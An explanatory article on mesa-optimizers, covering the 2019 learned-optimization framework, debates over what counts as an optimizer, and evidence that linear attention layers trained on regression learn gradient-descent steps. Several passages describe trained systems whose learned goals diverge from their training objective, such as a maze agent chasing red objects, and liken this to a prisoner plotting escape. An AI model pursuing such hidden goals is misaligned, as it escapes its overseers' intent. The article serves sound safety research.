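# Weak mesa-optimizers inside neural networks, and whether gradient descent reliably produces them

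## Optimizers, least squares and learning from a prompt

A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that training has built inside a machine-learning model. The term comes from AI safety research, where it first referred to a speculative danger, a network that pursues a goal its makers never chose. But the examples researchers have since studied most closely are parts of neural networks that only fit a simple linear rule to a handful of numbers in the input. Understanding that work requires some background on how training sets a network's weights, what a transformer does with its input, and the basic statistics of line-fitting.

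### Training, and optimizers inside what it produces

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula is arranged in layers, and a typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. A loss function measures how far the network's output on an example is from the right one, and training looks for weights that make the average loss over a large set of examples small.

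Nobody can solve that problem exactly for deep networks, so practitioners reduce the loss in small steps instead. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, all of which can be computed together using the chain rule of calculus. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, then repeats. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a few examples drawn at random. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a review of the field, credits the method to Robbins and Monro and treats it as the core strategy for large problems.

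In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) called this training procedure the base optimizer. If the network it produces runs an optimization algorithm of its own, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", the counterpart of "meta". The quantity it optimizes is its mesa-objective, as distinct from the loss or reward used in training. By their definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. The definition is still disputed, and Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP that optimization is notoriously hard to define.

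The 2019 paper applied the term "mesa-optimizer" to a whole network, but later work also applies it to components. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) used it for a mechanism spread over several layers, because training had produced that mechanism.

Hubinger and his co-authors worried that training might produce a powerful optimizer when nobody intended one. They also worried that its objective might differ from the training objective without anyone noticing, because the two agree on all the training data. Suppose engineers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects instead. Engineers cannot distinguish the two objectives from behavior in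 training, which is why Hubinger argued on AXRP for a definition based on a network's internals. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of the day produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they expected the phenomenon mainly in more advanced ones.

They did offer an argument about when training would favor one. Let the base optimizer have a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the space of candidates. Let the environment contain N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Finding a network that can do x bits of search when it runs costs f(x) bits, and the base optimizer has to spread what is left over all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

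(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second does not, so in a varied enough environment, building a searcher works better than tuning a response to every case. The paper presents this as a toy model and also gives a reason gradient descent might not find a searcher. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it can reach an optimizer only along a path of networks that improve at nearly every step. Half of an optimization algorithm may not improve performance at all, in which case no such path exists.

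Most of that discussion concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of the argument, a commenter suggested that a model trained only to predict could also become a mesa-optimizer if its training data were diverse enough. The best-studied candidates are predictors of this kind, and nearly all of them are transformers.

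### What a transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design for machine translation that was later used in large language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original base model), and sends the whole sequence through a stack of layers. During a forward pass, which is one run from input to output, the layers change the vectors while the weights stay fixed.

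Each layer has two main parts. A small feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Each part adds its result to the existing vector, so later layers work on a running total.

An attention layer first multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what information is relevant to the token, the key describes what information the token contains, and the value is the information it can contribute to an update. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each visible token, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. These scores determine how much of each value goes into the update. In models that predict the next token, a mask hides later positions so that the model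 can't use the token it is meant to predict. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

In the standard version, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The update is then a weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues also divided the scores by the square root of the key's length to keep them from growing too large.

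Linear attention began as a way to save computation. With softmax, computation grows with the square of the sequence length because the layer compares every query with every key. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) replaced the exponential with a dot product of transformed queries and keys. The layer can then multiply keys by values first, add up the products once, and reuse the sum for every query, so computation grows only in proportion to the length. This version still divided by the sum of the weights. The regression studies use a simpler form. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) removed the softmax and used the raw scores as weights.

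Here are the two versions for a single head with query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ. The numbers are for a query of 1 and two tokens, whose keys are 1 and 2 and whose values are 2 and 3.

| | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(k·q) vᵢ | Σᵢ (kᵢ·q) vᵢ |
| Weights on the two values | 0.27 and 0.73 | 1 and 2 |
| Result | 2.73 | 8 |

The softmax result must lie between the two values, but the linear result can be any size, positive or negative. The name "linear" is a little misleading, since the layer multiplies queries, keys and values together, and all three come from the same tokens. Doubling every token's vector therefore makes the update eight times as large.

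### Learning from examples in the prompt

A prompt is the input that a user gives a trained model. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a short list of French words and their English translations: "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". A capable language model continues with "dog", with no change to its weights and no instruction to translate.

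In-context learning means better performance on a task thanks to data in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) focused on this ability in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The paper describes training as an outer loop that adjusts the weights over a huge body of text, and in-context learning as an inner loop in which the model adapts to a single sequence within a forward pass. It deliberately leaves open whether the inner loop learns anything new or only recognizes a task the model had already met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still listed how the ability emerges, and why it works,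 among the things to explore.

This question is hard to settle with language models, because nobody can say exactly which tasks their training text contained. Garg and colleagues therefore trained a transformer from scratch on numbers instead of text. Each prompt gave some inputs, each followed by the output of a hidden function, and then a new input whose output the network had to predict. In the simplest case, the function was linear, with 20 random coefficients that were redrawn for every prompt. The trained network predicted about as well as least squares, the optimal method for this problem.

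Memory cannot account for that. The network had seen 32 million sets of coefficients in training, and using the best match among them would still have left an error of around 0.2. With 40 examples in the prompt, its error was below 0.001. So it was computing something from the examples, but these results don't show which procedure it used, because quite different procedures can produce nearly the same predictions.

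### Fitting a line to two points

In a minimal version of the problem, the prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 3), each an input x followed by an output y. The model is y = wx, a straight line through the origin, so only the slope w is unknown. No slope fits both points, because fitting the first requires w = 2 and fitting the second requires w = 1.5.

Least squares picks the slope that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Half of that sum, a convention that tidies the algebra, is

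L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²].

Its gradient is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 3) = 5w − 8. The gradient is zero at the lowest point, w = 8/5 = 1.6. For a new input of 3, the fitted line predicts 4.8.

Both numbers in the gradient come from the prompt. The 8 is the sum of each input times its output, 1×2 + 2×3, and the 5 is the sum of the squared inputs, 1² + 2². The least-squares solution is 8/5.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large parameters, which makes the estimate more stable when the data are few or noisy. With a penalty of w²/2, the gradient becomes 6w − 8 and the slope drops to 8/6, about 1.33. The prediction at x = 3 falls from 4.8 to 4. A heavier penalty would pull the slope further toward zero.

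Gradient descent reaches the answer without dividing. At w = 0, the loss is 6.5 and the gradient is −8. The gradient's magnitude matches the 8 that linear attention produced from the same numbers in the table, and this match is the basis of the constructions that make an attention layer perform a gradient step. A step of size 0.1 from w = 0 moves the slope to 0.8 and cuts the loss to 1.7. Further steps of the same size move the slope to 1.2 and then 1.4, halving the remaining distance to 1.6 each time. A step of size 0.2 from w = 0 reaches 1.6 immediately.

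A step size of 0.2 solves the problem in one move only because 0.2 is one divided by 5, the sum of the squared inputs in this prompt. If the second example were (3, 5), the squared inputs would add up to 10 and the products to 17, so the least-squares slope would be 1.7. A step size of 0.2 would then overshoot from zero to 3.4, where the loss is the same as at the start, and the next step would return to zero. The perfect step size for this new prompt is 0.1, which covered only half the distance in the original one. With several inputs in place of one, the sum of squares becomes a matrix, and even a single prompt can require long steps in some directions and short ones in others. Rescaling the directions accordingly is called preconditioning.

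A network's weights are frozen by the time a prompt arrives, so a step size stored in them is the same for every prompt. Training can at most find a step size that works well on average, and von Oswald and colleagues reported in 2022 that it does. Solving every prompt would take more steps or a computation that adapts to the inputs in the prompt.

Under the toy model from 2019, this setting should favor a mesa-optimizer, because each prompt is a new situation with its own right answer, the supply of prompts is endless, and one short procedure handles them all. But an argument that a procedure would be useful is not evidence that gradient descent finds it, and neither is a proof that some setting of the weights would carry it out. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) divides the theoretical literature accordingly, into work that leaves out training and work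 that follows the weights as they change. Can training produce a network that does this calculation internally, and does it do so reliably?

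## What counts as a weak mesa-optimizer, and what "reliably" means

Whether gradient descent reliably produces mesa-optimizers depends on what "mesa-optimizer" and "reliably" mean, and people who agree about the experiments still disagree about both terms. For example, a least-squares solver inside a transformer is hard to classify because it solves a standard optimization problem, but its whole procedure may consist of only a few multiplications and additions.

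### The 2019 definition, clause by clause

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of candidates using an explicitly represented objective, and a mesa-optimizer as an optimizer that a base optimizer produced. Because the search must be internal, a transformer that predicts well on regression problems qualifies only if it runs a solver internally.

The candidates may be outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". The slopes of a line presumably qualify, since the 2019 paper counts ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters. It is less clear that a solver searches. For the two-point prompt (1, 2), (2, 3), a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the slope from 0 to 0.8 without comparing the two slopes. The closed-form solution divides 8 by 5 and considers no candidates. But a single gradient step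 of size 0.2 from 0 multiplies 8 by 0.2, which is the same arithmetic, so a definition that admits the step and rejects the division classifies the same calculation in two different ways.

The slope may not even appear in the network. In *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a forum writer, Blaine, explains that for linear models a network can update the data instead of the parameters. After the step to 0.8, it subtracts what the line already accounts for, so the outputs 2 and 3 become 1.2 and 1.4, and the next step uses these new values. Nothing in the network then stores the current slope, although anyone who knows the procedure can work it out.

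The solver least clearly meets the requirement of an explicit objective. It needs the gradient, 5w − 8, which it can compute without computing the loss. Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), took "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the objective from the system. A person who understood the solver could work out from its update rule that the objective is squared error, but they would be inferring it from a formula. The same is true of much hand-written software. A least-squares routine can compute the answer directly, with no code that evaluates the loss, and few people would deny that it solves an optimization problem.

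The requirement that a base optimizer produce the mesa-optimizer excludes solvers that engineers build in by hand and seems to include anything that training finds. However, the 2019 paper sets aside what it calls meta-optimization, in which the task itself is optimization, and focuses on networks that optimize because doing so helps with some other task. A transformer trained only on regression problems is close to that boundary. Its loss rewards correct predictions and doesn't directly require a solver, but it's hard to think of a training task that would more plainly encourage one. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) make a related complaint in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* Researchers in this area usually train their models explicitly for in-context learning, whereas in language models the ability emerges without such training.

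So a strict reader can reject the solver for two or three reasons. Hubinger and colleagues had expected real cases to be hard to judge.

### The dispute over hard-coded objectives

The explicit objective became the main point of dispute in 2022, after von Oswald and colleagues reported that an attention layer had learned to behave like one step of gradient descent. The researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice" in a comment on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post summarizing the work.

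A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, disagreed, distinguishing programs that can compute the derivative of any function from programs that compute one particular function that happens to be a derivative. Software for training neural networks is the first kind, which is why an engineer can replace the loss without changing the rest of the code. The attention layer is the second kind, and nostalgebraist considered it "vacuous" to call it an optimizer, because for any program one can write down a quantity that is highest exactly when the program does what it does. On this view, the layer performs gradient-descent-on-squared-error as a single fixed operation, rather than applying gradient descent to a separate objective.

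Hubinger and colleagues had already addressed part of this problem in their 2019 paper by distinguishing the mesa-objective, which a system uses in its own calculations, from a behavioral objective, which an observer infers from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective if the observer accepts "1 for behaving as it does, 0 otherwise", but knowing that objective is useless because it was constructed to fit the bottle cap's behavior.

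Squared error is a better candidate than that. A researcher can write it down before looking at the network's answers and use it to make falsifiable predictions about how the network will respond to new prompts. Calling the attention layer's objective vacuous is therefore too strong, but nostalgebraist is right that the objective is hard-coded, and this matters more.

The natural remedy is to require that an optimizer be retargetable, meaning that changing one identifiable part would make it optimize something else. The forum poster thought this made a lot of sense, edited the post to mention it, and then asked how it would work in detail. Would a circuit qualify if a cue in the prompt could switch it between minimizing squared error, absolute error and the largest single error? What if no cue worked, but a researcher could cause the switch by editing one weight? And how much of the circuit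 can the researcher edit before the result is a new circuit?

For the two-point prompt, the best slope is 1.6 for squared error, 1.5 for the sum of absolute errors and 5/3 for the largest error. A network that switched from minimizing squared error to minimizing the sum of absolute errors would therefore change its prediction at an input of 3 from 4.8 to 4.5. If it switched to minimizing the largest error, it would predict 5.

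Whether a solver can do this depends on its implementation. In ordinary code, each step of gradient descent on squared error multiplies every example's error by its input and adds up the results. Replacing each error with its sign, +1 or −1, gives a step on absolute error instead, so a programmer can retarget the solver by changing one line. A linear attention layer can't be changed this way because it only multiplies and adds, and no finite number of those operations produces a sign function. The same algorithm can therefore pass the test in one implementation and fail it in another, which supports the post author's suspicion that there is no clear cutoff.

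Retargeting a search means changing its objective while keeping the search itself the same. If a programmer gives a chess engine an evaluation function that rewards losing pieces, the same search will find moves that lose them. The solver's objective changes with every prompt only in a weaker sense. The examples determine the loss, much as each move gives a chess engine a new position. The 2019 worry about misaligned goals requires the stronger kind of change, because it assumes that a system can stay competent while its goal goes wrong. That can't easily happen when the objective is built into the solver's arithmetic.

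Another commenter accepted the word "optimizer" but thought it settled very little, because most functions, such as (x² − 2)², are safe to optimize. On this view, the danger comes from an objective that scores options by their consequences in the real world. One reply pointed out that this can't be part of the definition of an optimizer, because then the gradient descent that trains neural networks wouldn't qualify either. People disagreed less about what the experiment could show. Some had argued that gradient descent would never favor a network with an optimization algorithm inside it, perhaps because the structure is too inefficient. The regression result counts against that claim, but it doesn't bear on the argument that training favors components that optimize fit to the data over ones that optimize real-world consequences.

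### People, thermostats and stored answers

Barnett, by contrast, thought the 2019 definition excluded too much, including humans, its standard example of mesa-optimizers. He argued that people making a decision usually consider three or four alternatives at most. They spend most of their effort coming up with these, and little comparing them against an explicit objective. He also imagined a simple network that has learned to walk toward the nearest key in a maze, because this was a good way to earn reward in training. It follows walls until it sees a key. It runs no search, but it can still pursue keys when its designers don't want it to.

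The replies in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* mostly dropped the requirement that a mesa-optimizer perform search, but kept the concern about misaligned goals. A coauthor of the 2019 paper was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. The important point was that a system's own goals can differ from the reward used to select it. Another commenter compared a prisoner who plots escape all day with one who plots for an hour a day and one who never plots. The part-time plotter has much the same personality as the prisoner who never plots, but the guards have to treat him like the full-time plotter. Likewise, a system may call for the same caution as a full optimizer if a substantial part of its behavior comes from explicit optimization toward the wrong goal.

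Barnett's maze-walker has something like a goal but runs no search, while the least-squares solver runs something close to a search but has no goal beyond the numbers in its prompt. Finding one of them in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training also produces the other.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, distinguished search from control. A searcher can try candidates and discard them, while a controller, such as a thermostat, steers a single process toward a target and can't go back to try an alternative. He was discussing reinforcement-learning agents that got better at choosing among slot machines while their weights stayed fixed, and he accepted that these might be closer to thermostats than to searchers.

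Gradient descent on squared error resembles both. The gradient 5w − 8 equals 5(w − 1.6), so each step is proportional to the remaining distance between w and 1.6. A heater that runs harder the colder the room gets follows the same rule. But the heater's owner sets its target in advance, while the solver's target is implicit in the examples. The solver can also change the slope any number of times before anything outside the network depends on it, whereas a thermostat can't make trial changes to a room's temperature without affecting the room.

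The researcher Beren Millidge classifies optimizers by when they do most of their computation. A direct optimizer solves each problem as it arrives. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from problems to answers during training and afterwards only applies it, so most of its computation is done in advance. One forum reader remarked that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) made a similar distinction between search at run time and heuristics tuned by training. It predicted that most models of the day would use heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training models than on running them.

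A learned solver can mix the two. For example, one that takes a single gradient step works directly from the examples in the prompt, but uses a step size learned in training. More generally, some researchers expect learned optimization to resemble how a chess grandmaster plays with one second to move, relying on habits formed over years of slower calculation.

We can apply these distinctions to five familiar systems. One is a lookup that finds the stored example whose input is nearest to the query and returns that example's output.

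| System | Search at run time | Objective | How to change the objective | When the work happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | None | None in use | Nothing to change | Design |
| Nearest-neighbor lookup | Over stored examples | Distance between inputs | Substitute another distance | Mostly when someone stores the answers |
| Closed-form least squares | None | Squared error, implicit in the formula | Derive a new formula | Run time |
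| Iterative least squares | Step by step through slopes | Squared error, through its gradient | Change the gradient rule | Run time |
| Chess engine | Over moves and replies | An evaluation function for positions | Substitute another function | Run time, often with heuristics tuned earlier |

The lookup is an awkward case for the 2019 definition. It compares every candidate, scores each by an explicit measure and picks the best, so on a literal reading it fits the definition better than closed-form least squares does. But for an input of 3 in the two-point prompt, it just copies the output of the nearest example and predicts 3, while least squares predicts 4.8. The distance it minimizes measures how similar an example is to the input, not how well a rule fits the examples. The 2019 paper did rule out a plain table that learns the output for each input separately, but a lookup that compares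 inputs differs slightly from that.

A weak mesa-optimizer is best defined by what it achieves on an objective, whether or not it visibly searches or can be retargeted. Training must have set its weights, and given a new prompt, it must compute parameters, or the predictions those parameters would give, that improve a fixed, narrow objective such as squared error on the examples. Researchers must also be able to state that objective in advance. Under this definition, the closed-form and iterative solvers both count if training built them, but the bottle cap and the lookup don't. A learned chess engine would be more than weak because it would choose moves by their predicted consequences, though only on a board. The definition accepts nostalgebraist's point about hard-coding but keeps davidad's term, which seems a reasonable compromise because it makes these systems possible to study.

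### Matching the answers without running the algorithm

A network's answers may not be enough to determine whether it meets a given definition of a weak mesa-optimizer. For example, on the prompt (1, 2), (2, 3), a single gradient step of size 0.2, a long run of small steps and the closed-form solution all give a slope of 1.6. Blaine points out more generally that two models can have the same loss and predictions without implementing the same algorithm.

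On some other prompts, the two algorithms give different answers. On (1, 2), (3, 5), the single step gives a slope of 3.4 and the closed-form solution gives 1.7. This is why researchers test networks on inputs unlike those in training, where algorithms that agreed on the training inputs may give different answers. But a run of small steps that continues long enough will match the closed-form solution on every prompt, so no test of outputs can distinguish the two. Researchers then have to look for intermediate results inside the network, and ideally alter them to see whether the answer changes as it would under the proposed algorithm.

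Comparing sensitivities is a stricter test than comparing answers. A model's sensitivity is the rate at which its output changes as the input changes, and researchers can measure how closely two models' sensitivities point in the same direction. Blaine accepts that, for linear models, perfect agreement means the models are the same up to a scale factor. Agreement was perfect for the single linear attention layer but not for some more realistic networks, and Blaine took this to mean that those networks were not doing plain gradient descent. Near agreement is harder to interpret, though, because a network could be running an approximate version of an algorithm. A good fit also proves less if researchers can adjust the reference algorithm until it fits the network.

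Blaine further argued that the one-layer result is close to trivial because a linear transformer and one step of gradient descent on a linear model are both linear operations. That goes too far, because they are linear in the query only once the examples are fixed. Both also depend on products of the examples' inputs and outputs, and training had to find the right products.

A stronger case of triviality comes from the algebra. A gradient step on a linear model can be rewritten as linear attention, and linear attention can be rewritten as a gradient step. Blaine describes a paper on GPT by Dai and colleagues that does the latter, treating the prompt's contribution in an attention layer as a "meta-gradient update". This relabeling works whatever the weights are, so it can't be evidence that training found anything in particular, and nostalgebraist's charge of vacuity fully applies to it.

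Two descriptions of a network can match on every output but differ on whether the network optimizes. Suppose the slopes behind the prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs carry noise of the same variance. The slope estimate with the lowest expected squared error is then exactly the ridge regression slope, which is 8/6 for the two-point prompt. One person may say that the network runs ridge regression, and another that it has simply learned how such data behave and predicts accordingly.

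Demski illustrated the same difficulty with the weather. A predictor that learns that rain always lasts two days has learned a fact about its world. But if the length and rhythm of rainy spells keep changing, a good predictor has to estimate them from recent days, and its model gradually becomes hard to distinguish from a general learning algorithm. He still thought there was a meaningful, though fuzzy, difference between learning a task and recognizing a familiar one.

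### Four claims about what gradient descent produces

"Gradient descent produces it" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The most modest claim is that suitable weights exist. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proved this for two procedures by constructing the weights. For a problem with d inputs, a transformer of constant depth can carry out one step of gradient descent if the size of its hidden vectors grows in proportion to d. It can also update a ridge regression solution to include one more example if that size grows in proportion to d². The larger size makes sense because an exact update has to keep track of how each input varies with every other. Such proofs establish only what an architecture could do, and no training run will ever produce most of the functions that networks can represent.

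A further claim is that such weights minimize the training loss. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* distinguishes this from the claim that such weights exist, and proves it for a single linear attention layer trained on random regression problems: at the global minimum, the layer carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. A network can reach the minimum without solving the problems. For example, a network might be trained on just two prompts, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 2), (3, 5), and be able to take only one gradient step from zero, with the same step size for both prompts. If the loss is the squared distance from the least-squares slopes of 1.6 and 1.7, the best step size is about 0.118. The network then arrives at slopes of about 0.95 and 2.01, which are both wrong, even though no other step size gives a lower loss.

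The 2019 argument depends more on the claim that training converges to a solver, since a minimum may exist without gradient descent finding it. Blaine contrasts the regression result with work by Zhang and colleagues (2022), who constructed transformer weights that perform correct logical inference and found that training did not reach them. For the two prompts above, every increase in the step size from 0 to 0.118 lowers the loss, so even a partly learned algorithm is useful. Longer algorithms may not be so easy to learn gradually. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished forum essay, argues that looping optimization algorithms should generally be hard for gradient descent to discover, and that finding a variant of gradient descent in simplified one-layer transformers does not refute this. The argument has some force, since a single layer contains no loop. But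 each layer of a deep network could supply another step, and if every added step lowers the loss, training might gradually build a sequence that it could not have found all at once.

"Reliably" belongs to the most demanding claim, that training produces a weak mesa-optimizer across random seeds, data and architectures. A seed determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training data, so different seeds can lead the same procedure to different networks. A few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. If five out of five succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Ten out of ten lower that limit to 26%, and it takes 59 successes without a failure to get it below 5%. These figures apply only to new seeds in the same setup.

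The claims are not ordered so that each one implies those before it. For example, training could reliably produce a solver that does not reach the global minimum, and this would still show that optimizers appear in practice.

Changing the architecture is a harder test than changing the seed. Blaine became suspicious of results from linear attention while working at a self-driving car company. Ordinary attention was too slow, so the team tried several linearized designs, and none of them worked even on toy problems. A training result for linear attention may therefore not carry over to the softmax attention that most models use. Separately, Shen and colleagues object that the theoretical work relies on hand-constructed weights and the experiments rely on training models for in-context learning. They say both differ considerably from how developers train language models in practice.

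## One attention layer trained on linear regression

A single linear attention layer trained on random regression problems is the simplest network known to contain a weak mesa-optimizer. It is far smaller than any language model, but researchers understand it unusually well. They can write down weights that perform a step of gradient descent, check whether training finds them, and prove that training must find them under certain assumptions.

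### A gradient step as a change to the labels

The construction that von Oswald and colleagues published relies on the option, mentioned earlier, of updating the data instead of the model's coefficients. It changes the labels, meaning the outputs given with the examples. Suppose a step changes the slope from w to w + Δw. The error on an example (x, y) is then

(w + Δw)x − y = wx − (y − Δw·x).

Changing the slope by Δw produces the same error as keeping the old slope and subtracting Δw·x from every label. A layer can therefore take a gradient descent step by changing only the labels.

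In the two-point example, where a step of size 0.1 moves the slope from 0 to 0.8, the layer treats the query the same way as the examples. If the query is 3, its token contains the input 3 and a zero in place of the missing label. The layer changes that zero to 0 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.4, and reversing the sign gives a prediction of 2.4.

The slope of 0.8 is itself 0.1 × (2×1 + 3×2), so the whole prediction is

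0.1 × (2×1×3 + 3×2×3) = 0.1 × (6 + 18) = 2.4.

Each product in the brackets is a label times the example's input times the query's input. Linear attention sums products of this form, value times key times query. The key and query matrices keep a token's input and drop its label. The value matrix keeps the label, with its sign reversed, and drops the input. A final matrix multiplies the result by 0.1. The query token's label is zero, so the token adds nothing to the sum even if the layer lets it attend to itself.

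With several inputs per example, the product of key and query becomes a dot product and nothing else changes. (Von Oswald and his co-authors average the squared error over the examples instead of adding it up, so in their notation this step has size 0.2.)

The construction requires each token to hold both an input and its label. Text does not come in such pairs, and a network that receives inputs and labels separately needs an earlier layer to join them. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats the construction but warns against using it to explain in-context learning in practical transformers, which violate its assumptions. Even in the simplified setting, the construction shows only that suitable weights exist.

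### What training found

To see whether training would produce them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer from small random weights. Each prompt had ten examples, each with ten input numbers between −1 and 1 and one label. The label was a linear combination of the inputs, without noise, and its ten hidden coefficients were redrawn for every prompt. The loss was the squared error on the query alone. Every training step used 2,048 new prompts.

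The researchers compared the trained layer with a second layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform one gradient step. They tuned only the second layer's step size, using 10,000 problems. On another 10,000 problems, the two layers had the same loss, about 0.2, and made almost the same predictions. The sensitivities of their predictions to the query, which for a linear model are the fitted coefficients, also pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

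The researchers also compared the trained weights with the construction. Only two products of the weight matrices affect the output, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After the researchers corrected for this scaling, the match was close enough to see by eye. They then averaged the trained and constructed weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the two original layers. If the original layers had used different mechanisms, the averaged layer would probably have had a higher loss.

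The two layers also behaved alike under conditions that training had not covered. When the inputs ranged up to twice as far as in training, both layers got worse by the same amount. The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once per prompt. With full-sized updates it soon diverged, as did gradient descent with the same step size. When they scaled each update down to 75%, the loss fell steadily for 50 rounds in both cases. There is no particular reason why a layer that had only learned to produce good final answers would also work as a repeatable update, so this is some of the better evidence that the layer had learned an update step.

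The main comparison used five random seeds. In a separate test with ten seeds, von Oswald and colleagues found that some runs made almost no progress for a long time before the loss dropped suddenly to the level that gradient descent reaches. Giving the layer two heads removed these delays.

The softmax mattered more, because a single softmax head could not match a gradient step with any learning rate or starting weights the researchers tried. They attribute this to an unwanted constant that softmax adds to every score, since e to the power of s is roughly 1 + s for small scores. A second head can subtract the constant, and the trained heads' weights showed this cancellation. With two heads, the layer came much closer to a gradient step but still had trouble reaching the loss of gradient descent.

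### The best weights, and whether training reaches them

These experiments don't show whether other weights would have let the layer do better. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali et al., 2024) proves that no other weights would, for a single head. The proof assumes that the inputs and the hidden coefficients follow standard normal distributions and that the labels have normally distributed noise. Under these assumptions, any weights that minimize the expected loss make the layer predict what one step of gradient descent from zero would predict, with the same step size for every prompt.

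Ridge regression is the best possible predictor for such data, and the proof shows that the layer's loss depends only on how far its coefficients are from the ridge coefficients. Lowering the loss therefore brings the layer closer to ridge regression, but the layer can't match it exactly because it only multiplies and adds. The ridge slope for the two-point prompt was 8/6. The layer can compute the 8, but it can't divide by the 6, which depends on the prompt.

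The layer could also use other products, such as inputs times inputs or labels times labels, but these don't help. Reversing the sign of the hidden coefficients reverses every label and the correct answer but doesn't change these products. Since both signs are equally likely, the products can't help predict the answer's sign. That leaves labels times inputs, multiplied by a constant. The best constant brings the step closest to the ridge coefficients on average over prompts. Finding it is another least-squares problem, similar to the one that gave a step size of 0.118 for two prompts in the earlier example.

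Real inputs rarely vary equally in all directions. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, Ahn and colleagues let the inputs have any covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how they vary together. They kept the hidden coefficients standard normal and left out the noise.

Suppose there are two independent inputs with variances 4 and 1, and hidden coefficients a and b. Averaged over many prompts, the first gradient step has components proportional to 4a and b. This overstates the first coefficient fourfold relative to the second, and no single step size can correct both. Preconditioning corrects them by dividing the first component by 4 and the second by 1.

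The best layer does nearly that. With n examples per prompt, it divides the gradient in a direction of variance λ by

(1 + 1/n)λ + T/n,

where T is the sum of the variances over all directions. With ten examples, the divisors in this case are 4.9 and 1.6 instead of 4 and 1. On average, the layer therefore recovers 82% of the first coefficient and 63% of the second. This caution resembles ridge regression, which also shrinks its estimates, and shrinks them most where the inputs vary least. With 1,000 examples the divisors are 4.009 and 1.006, and the caution has almost gone.

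Gradient descent may not find the best setting, because the prediction depends on the value weights multiplied by the key and query weights, which makes the loss non-convex. In the simplest version of the problem, the loss is ½(uv − 1)², which is lowest when the two weights u and v multiply to 1. At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum, so training that starts there never moves. If training starts at u = v = 0.1, both weights grow until they reach 1. If it starts at u = 0.1 and v = −0.1, both shrink toward zero and training gets stuck, although any difference in their magnitudes would let it escape.

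Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training a single linear attention layer does reach a global minimum. They made four main assumptions:

- Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as its steps become infinitely small.
- The supply of prompts is infinite, with normally distributed inputs and noiseless linear labels.
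- One matrix replaces the separate key and query matrices.
- The starting weights are small, and their signs rule out cases like u = 0.1 and v = −0.1. Entries that the construction does not need start at zero.

The layer then converges to the same preconditioned step that Ahn and colleagues identified. The theorem covers one family of random starting weights, and the three researchers left others for future work.

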